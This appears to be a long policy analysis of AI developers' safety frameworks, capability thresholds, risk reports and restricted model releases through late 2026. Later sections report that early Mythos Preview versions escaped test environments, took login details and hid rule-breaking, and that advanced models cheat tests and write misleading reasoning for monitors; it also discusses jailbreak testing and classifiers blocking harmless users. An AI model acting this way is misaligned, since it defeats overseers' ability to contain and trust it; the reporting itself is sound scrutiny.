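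For novel weapons, Anthropic relied on experts who probed the model for dangerous help. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses prevented the model from replacing scarce experts.

This judgement also depended on an earlier model. The same kinds of weakness had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 three weeks before, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on them. Anthropic was not certain about its earlier verdicts. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 described the verdict on that model as much less clear than before, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed that model below the threshold with some uncertainty.

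Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 expanded biology safeguards, which restrict research abilities that could be used for good or harm. CB-2 would require similar protections, at least as strong as ASL-3 and applied to more uses. The lower classification therefore seems to have made little difference to ordinary users. It mainly spared Anthropic from doing additional work for policymakers and announcing that a model could replace leading weapons experts.

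To assess automated research, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved. The model scored 55.8%, and Anthropic believes a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. The company also had not observed a sustained doubling of progress because of AI. The 29-point gap is large, but Anthropic chose both the test and the 85% threshold.

Anthropic described METR's outside testing as consistent with its own conclusion. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks to test its capabilities. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The testing supports Anthropic's view of the model's abilities, but it did not independently determine the tier.

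Anthropic then relied on the Opus 5.5 verdict for two cheaper models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was close behind Opus 5.5 on the company's combined capability index, scoring 167.93 against 169.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 was well behind, and Anthropic used only automated tests to assess its biological abilities. Reusing a verdict is reasonable when a model is clearly weaker, but a mistake about Opus 5.5 would probably affect all three models.

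### How the rules have moved

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

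Anthropic mainly argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its highest tiers to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

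Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. It makes no commitment to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the case it describes in arguing for the rewrite and thinks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances other than the two it commits to.

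OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind presents some of its protections as recommendations for the industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Each company could accurately cite the others' conduct as a reason to relax its own requirements.

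Anthropic has also changed many details of its policy. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the company had found that frequent deadlines left less time for better testing. It also dropped the requirement to spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model had little effect on the risk.

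Changes to the thresholds are more serious because the same model can then get a different verdict. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. In April it clarified that "doubling" meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, which would be easier to double.

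In July, Anthropic ruled out another way of crossing the threshold. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a third of its old pace without AI tools, but the tools triple it. The overall pace stays the same, so under version 3.4 the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic made this change because the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI's contribution keeps being offset by slower progress elsewhere, the trend may continue without accelerating.

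The threshold for novel weapons has also changed. In 2025, a model reached it if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by greatly speeding up existing work. Since a revision in May 2026, a model reaches it only if it could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in developing a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic says the revised threshold more closely matches the threat it is concerned about. But the weaknesses found in Opus 5.5 are much better evidence that it could not replace such a specialist than that it could not speed up a state programme.

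Critics reply that a threshold does not bind a company that rewrites it as its models get close. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. The August risk report covers Anthropic's models up to a date one week after the July revision took effect. Anthropic's argument for the revision makes sense, since a measure of self-improvement should not count every useful tool. Still, when a revision comes this late, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is a correction or a convenient change.

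*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends the February rewrite on balance. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company will not keep, but warns that competitors may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This defence is strongest for the promise to pause, because Anthropic openly said what it could no longer promise. It is weaker for a changed definition, because fewer models reach the threshold even though its name stays the same.

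### What a risk report adds to a system card

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so they can use a dangerous model internally for months before publishing its card. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its public models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own. If Anthropic identifies such an increase in risk between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also report cases where its safeguards differed from what it had previously described.

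Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the public might never have learned of it from a system card.

The report also disclosed that Anthropic had not run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As a result, Anthropic revised its earlier risk verdict for known weapons for the worse. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Its estimate for automated research stayed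 at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic was less confident because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praised the company for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, assuming it had not left out the worst. A developer has little commercial reason to publish a safeguard failure like the missing classifiers. Anthropic's rule requiring it to report such deviations may have contributed to this disclosure, although it is impossible to tell from one disclosure how many others a company withholds.

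Anthropic can redact a risk report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from attackers or preserve someone's privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, and they can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received the full text, but Anthropic says some information is now too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

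Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The July change to the threshold affected which safeguards Anthropic recommends for the industry. It also made compulsory review less likely and made the commitments to delay that depend on rivals less likely to apply, because both use the same definition.

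Anthropic has invited reviews without being required to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions. Version 3.4 would let reviewers in a compulsory review publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information.

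### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers gave a score, their reasons and supporting quotations for each company on each criterion.

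Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal without developing new practices.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
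| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including transparency | 20% | 75% |

Transparency towards outsiders is one of six parts of the governance score, alongside decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and risk culture. Governance had the widest gap between the median and the best practice. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

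Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, or wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. A company can therefore respond to a worrying test result in several ways without breaking its framework, and outsiders cannot predict which it will choose. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic at least publishes a list of changes with its reasons, so its revisions are easier to criticise than those of a company that only replaces the text.

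The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. They also depend on the researchers' judgement and on the choice of mature industries as the standard. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy it replaced less than three months later.

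## Releases that company test results changed

A framework that scores badly on paper may still work when a company gets a worrying test result. The releases below are the best-documented cases in which a leading developer reported a dangerous ability and then added safeguards or limited access.

| Model | Date | Worrying ability | What the developer did | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
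| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Help with biological and chemical weapons | Public release with ASL-3 safeguards | Written tier, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | Help with biological and chemical weapons | Public release with "High" safeguards | Written tier, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cyberattack | Release with "High" safeguards | Written tier, as a precaution |
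| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cyberattack | Access for selected partners only | A separate decision |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | September to November 2026 | Cyberattack | Access for selected defenders, then general release after 13 days | A head start for defenders |

### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 release

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, the policy also required them for models that Anthropic had not yet found to be far enough below that threshold.

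The company ran more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing. In some, the model answered virology questions or helped solve laboratory problems. Another tested whether it could design DNA that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Experts also questioned the model at length to see how much dangerous help they could get.

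One trial came closer to the threat that the policy describes. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which biodefence experts then graded. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The Opus 4 system card reports average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, each plus or minus 13 percentage points, so Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

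The result was on the acceptable side of the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. The margins help explain why, since they allow a factor as low as 1.3 (if the true averages were 50% and 38%) or as high as 6.3 (if they were 76% and 12%). Both extremes are unlikely, but the trial was too imprecise to place the model confidently on either side of the limits.

Other evidence pointed towards the higher tier. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous leading model, on some of the weapons-related tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, showed more modest gains and did not approach the threshold, so the precautionary trigger could still separate two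 models from the same generation at that time.

However, the tests were only part of the reason for the decision. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before the policy required them, and it wanted to start finding their faults. This earlier decision makes the case weaker evidence than it first appears that a bad score can force a company to act.

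Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 4 that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones, but it did not restrict who could use the model. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions, because an attacker would need help over a long project. It did not design them to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and let some vetted organisations apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

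Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice.

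Anthropic published the system card and a separate report on the protections when it released Opus 4. It left out details of the weapons scenarios it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. It said it was still evaluating the model and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) provided more evidence. Within a year, Claude models had gone from scoring below leading experts to scoring comfortably above them on a test of solving virology laboratory problems. Anthropic also contrasted its planning trial with a 2023 experiment of similar design, which found no statistically significant benefit from the AI models of that time.

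The laboratory evidence was much weaker. In a 2024 pilot study, eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement, and the study was too small to detect anything but a huge effect. A later, larger trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results.

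Nobody has shown that the precaution was necessary. The planning trial supports the concern that Opus 4 could help a novice plan a weapon on paper, but it is not evidence that the novice could then make one. A lack of known attacks would not show that the precaution was unnecessary, because such attacks are rare and the safeguards may have deterred some. The main argument for the precaution is that its drawbacks are small compared with even a slight chance of a pandemic. Anthropic reported moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests.

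### OpenAI's first "High" classifications

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably reach its "High" tier for biology and chemistry. It first applied that tier in July, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. In August it applied the tier to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI's tests covered laboratory procedures, virology and the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, and outside biosecurity specialists ran their own tests. But OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model would give a novice real help, so the company had to judge how well the results would apply to an actual attempt.

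For both models, OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold and was applying the tier as a precaution. Anthropic had used essentially the same reasoning two months before. The similarity is reassuring in one respect, because rivals with different tests and definitions reached similar conclusions at around the same time. However, each could see what the other had done, so their judgements were not fully independent.

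Like Anthropic, OpenAI released the models to the public with additional safeguards. One automated system checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second, more capable system checks whether the answer would be dangerous. OpenAI can also ban accounts. Before release, OpenAI said, testers spent about 5,000 hours looking for weaknesses in GPT-5 and its safeguards.

OpenAI gave its first "High" classification in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. A model reaches this threshold if it can either carry out complete attacks against reasonably well-defended targets or automatically find and exploit flaws that would be useful in real attacks. OpenAI tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, simulated networks and known flaws in web applications. It regards good results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for the "High"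 tier, because the test environments lack many of the defences found in real networks.

OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It released the model to paying ChatGPT customers immediately but delayed access through its programming interface, which attackers could use to automate requests on a large scale. It also sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model and started a trusted access scheme for security professionals.

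OpenAI continued to classify its leading models as "High" in biology after GPT-5. This is prudent if their abilities keep growing, but it makes the classification less informative. A reader who sees only the tier cannot tell whether a model has clearly crossed the threshold or OpenAI is still unsure.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Two months after GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic went further and did not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It had been using an early version internally since 24 February 2026. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, a check it had not done for any earlier model.

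Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability with two benchmarks and an exercise based on the Firefox web browser. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card, the model solved every task in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and scored 0.83 out of 1 on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. The perfect Cybench score shows strong hacking ability, but the benchmark is now too easy to measure its full extent.

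The Firefox results were more informative. In a technical post published with the system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned flaws in the browser into working attacks 181 times. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

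The company concluded that these abilities would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if the model were available to everyone. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview under terms that limit them to cybersecurity work. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Most maintain or protect software that many others rely on, so a fix by one partner can protect millions of people who have no access to the model.

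Draft material about Mythos had already leaked, and Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing a model with advanced abilities that the company said posed security risks. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell sharply after that report, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Because of the leak, attackers and investors learned of the model's risks before Anthropic was ready to explain what it could do or who would get it.

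The system card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model that it was not selling to the general public, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted. Anthropic published it on the day of the announcement, six weeks after internal use began. The card disclosed that earlier versions of the model had escaped from isolated test environments, taken login details and concealed that they had broken rules. The final version did such things much less often, but Anthropic warned that its greater ability made the rare failures more serious.

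#### Did a written tier cause the restriction?

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so no result on the hacking tests could have moved the model into a higher tier.

In the areas the policy covered, Anthropic found catastrophic risk low. It rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons very low with its safeguards in place. It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even with a general release, but was substantially uncertain. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI speeding up research. It concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that the model was below the automated-research threshold.

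Participants in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about the footnote. One reading is that the policy failed, because it would have allowed the release of a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public. A commenter replied that the policy deals with other kinds of danger, and that the company could reasonably respond differently to a specific threat.

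Both points are fair, but the first matters more for judging voluntary frameworks. Anthropic used good judgement where its rules had a gap, but it could have released the model without breaking them, and its policy set no conditions for ending such a restriction. However, a written tier would not necessarily have been stricter. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and when its model may have crossed it, the company released the model with safeguards.

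Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking a rule that did apply. When Anthropic deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came too late. The dispute is partly about when a model counts as publicly deployed, which is less clear if a company gives it to partners before announcing it.

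#### What the partners found and fixed

The oldest flaw Anthropic described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it, but Anthropic said in its April post that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. It withheld details of the others so that attackers could not use them.

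The figure is low partly because Anthropic had only recently found many of the flaws. It also shows the limits of a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the slowest part of cybersecurity is now checking, reporting and fixing the large number of flaws that models can find. A maintainer has to confirm that each flaw is real and write a fix that does not break anything else, and then users have to install it. Many partners now use Mythos Preview to write fixes and to check new software before releasing it.

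In the meantime, Anthropic kept using the model heavily for its own work, including coding, generating data and other tasks that, according to a company risk update, the model carries out with some independence. The restriction therefore reduced the danger from outside attackers but not the danger of the model misbehaving inside the company, where it had much greater access to sensitive systems. According to Marcus, Anthropic released the model with added safeguards two months after the announcement.

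### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google took a similar approach in autumn 2026, but for a much shorter time. Earlier, in a November 2025 edition of its comparison, the Future of Life Institute reported that a Google model had crossed an early-warning line for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the threshold itself. Google's test used eight challenges covering skills such as scouting a target, building tools and avoiding detection.

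Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next leading model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* and described it as suitable for programming, office work and cyber defence. Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google first gave the model to a small group of testers working on cyber defence and planned to extend access once satisfied that it was robust enough.

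These early users came from Google's Fairwind Program, a trusted access scheme. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other important defenders should have advanced models before new threats arrive. Vetted defenders could use Argon without its usual guardrails. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that the model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

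The programme has more than 650 partners, compared with about 40 organisations for Mythos Preview when Project Glasswing launched. Google says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that partners must give access only to their own security teams and protect accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication. A larger group can repair more software, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and makes it harder for Google to monitor use of the model.

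Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, 13 days after announcing it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest version of the Argon card to the same day. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, covers weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with sections on external testing and resistance to jailbreaks. Google found that AI was automating some parts of the research process but not significantly speeding it up from start to finish.

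Two weeks later, on 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a stronger Google model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, and Google again gave it first to a group of cyber defenders. TrustList's summary of the launch, also titled *Gemini 4 Carbon*, lists the model's scores on three security benchmarks: ExploitGym (54.8%), CWE-bench (71.0%) and SEC-bench Pro (88.2%). Google measured these without guardrails, so they are pre-mitigation results. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

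Google first promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" without giving a date. It then made Carbon generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) also describes the earlier stage as a limited release to cybersecurity companies.

Carbon's restriction lasted 13 days, the same as Argon's. This could be a coincidence, or Google may have planned both releases around a fixed head start of about two weeks. A fixed head start would give defenders time, but its length would not depend on what the company learned during it. Two weeks is also short if, as Anthropic says, fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Partners could fix their most urgent flaws in that time, but most users would probably still be running unpatched software.

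Under its framework, Google must approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model that has reached a capability threshold. A limited release can come earlier, so the company can announce a model and put it to use while still preparing the evidence for a wider release.

### Are these announcements marketing?

Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" against Anthropic applies at least as well to Google's launches. Google praised both models' abilities when it announced them, and it published Carbon's price the day it limited access. The testing company Artificial Analysis could also score Carbon while the public could not use it, so Google could compete in its rankings. Restricting a model for less than two weeks loses few sales, and it signals to customers that the product is powerful.

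The companies also produced most of the evidence. They chose the benchmarks, ran many of the tests and decided which discoveries to describe. Readers will be impressed to hear that a model found a critical flaw in hospital software, but they can't know how hard the flaw was to find or whether an older model could have found it.

The charge is less convincing for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, although it could still sell access to partners. More importantly, outsiders could check part of its claim. OpenBSD's developers had no reason to help Anthropic advertise, and they would not have patched their software unless the bug was real. In thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, which rested on a general worry, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely used software.

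Some of Anthropic's disclosures are also unlikely to attract business customers, such as its report that early versions of a model stole login details and hid what they had done. Such candour may make a company look trustworthy, but it is riskier than publishing only impressive scores.

For Mythos Preview, the flaws are good evidence that the danger was real, whatever commercial benefit Anthropic hoped to gain from the publicity. The case is less clear for Argon and Carbon, because a two-week head start for defenders is hard to distinguish from a staged product launch from outside the company. Google's explanation would be supported by evidence that partners used the 13 days to fix serious flaws, or by a case in which Google extended the period because a test went badly.

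### Models that stay inside the company

In all of these cases, the developer eventually let at least some outsiders use the model. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that by late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had much more powerful models that they had not released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article was based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

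The sources said that the newest models were difficult or even impossible to contain in some internal tests, for two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to detect cheating, but the most advanced models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

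Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

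The number of sources makes the article hard to dismiss, and both companies have publicly acknowledged the general problem. But the sources are anonymous, and the article contains no test scores or thresholds. Readers cannot tell whether a particular model failed an evaluation, whether staff expect it to fail, or whether they distrust the evaluations. The sources may also be unrepresentative, since worried employees have more reason to speak to a journalist.

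If companies keep their most dangerous models to themselves, the public will usually get no system card for them. Anthropic chose to make an exception for Mythos Preview, and it disclosed Model 2 under a policy that it had written and could change.

Published cases alone can't show how well voluntary disclosure works, because the number of unpublished findings is unknown. If developers have published six adverse findings, those could be all they had or only six of 60. Any unpublished findings probably also differ from the published ones, because a company has less reason to announce a dangerous capability that it released by mistake or could not contain. Only someone with access to the companies' internal test records could count the unpublished findings.

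## Whether safeguards and access limits hold

Finding a dangerous capability in a model protects people only if the limits that follow work. Those limits fail if users can get round the safeguards, if the wrong people gain access to a restricted model, or if those people can find the same ability in another model. Much more evidence on these questions has become available since June 2026, because Anthropic now offers the same model with and without some of its safeguards.

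### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Fable 5's classifiers screen requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, the user is notified and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, so most people still get an answer.

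Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one subject at a time. Glasswing partners got a version without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to lift the biology safeguards for biologists while keeping the cyber ones. It also stores all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

The biology safeguards are much broader than those on earlier models, and at launch they covered most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic widened them partly because its models, without special training, beat specialised protein models in a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

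Before Fable 5's release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break its safeguards for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester tried harmful cyber requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

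In November, Anthropic again released two versions of one model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted version through separate verification programmes. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards reduced the score only slightly on that benchmark, but they would presumably reduce performance far more on security work.

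### The safety margin and its cost

Many security requests are dual use, meaning that they could help either a defender or an attacker. Anthropic sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aim to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), finding flaws that other models would miss | Aim to block everything |
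| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs | Aim to allow, but block some by mistake |

A classifier can't classify every request correctly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious, because one that gets slightly past the classifier may only unlock requests that Anthropic would have allowed if it had been sure they were harmless.

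At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also includes people who never ask about security or biology, so a security engineer would trigger the safeguards much more often.

Most blocked users are probably harmless, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the classifiers intervene in 5,000 of 100,000 sessions, and one session in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse. Even if the classifiers catch all 100 attempts, the other 4,900 interventions, or 98%, affect harmless users. Stopping a serious attack may justify this, but the harmless users affected include the defenders the company wants to help.

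Outside measurements could show whether a developer is blocking too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, so a developer should not be able to score well just by blocking more.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its own trusted access scheme for cybersecurity in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company predicted that other developers would soon offer models with strong hacking abilities, some with downloadable weights. It wanted defenders to have such tools first.

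A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026) called this the opposite of Anthropic's approach. The two companies differed less on OpenAI's least restricted models, which OpenAI gave to far fewer people. The table combines OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

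| Model | Who qualified at launch | What it unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Fewer refusals, and analysis of finished software without its source code |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access (May) | Verified defenders | Malware analysis, checking fixes, writing a demonstration attack for a published flaw |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May) | Defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, after stronger checks | Penetration testing, including trying the demonstration attack on a live system |

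OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. At the middle access level, safeguards still blocked the theft of login details, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

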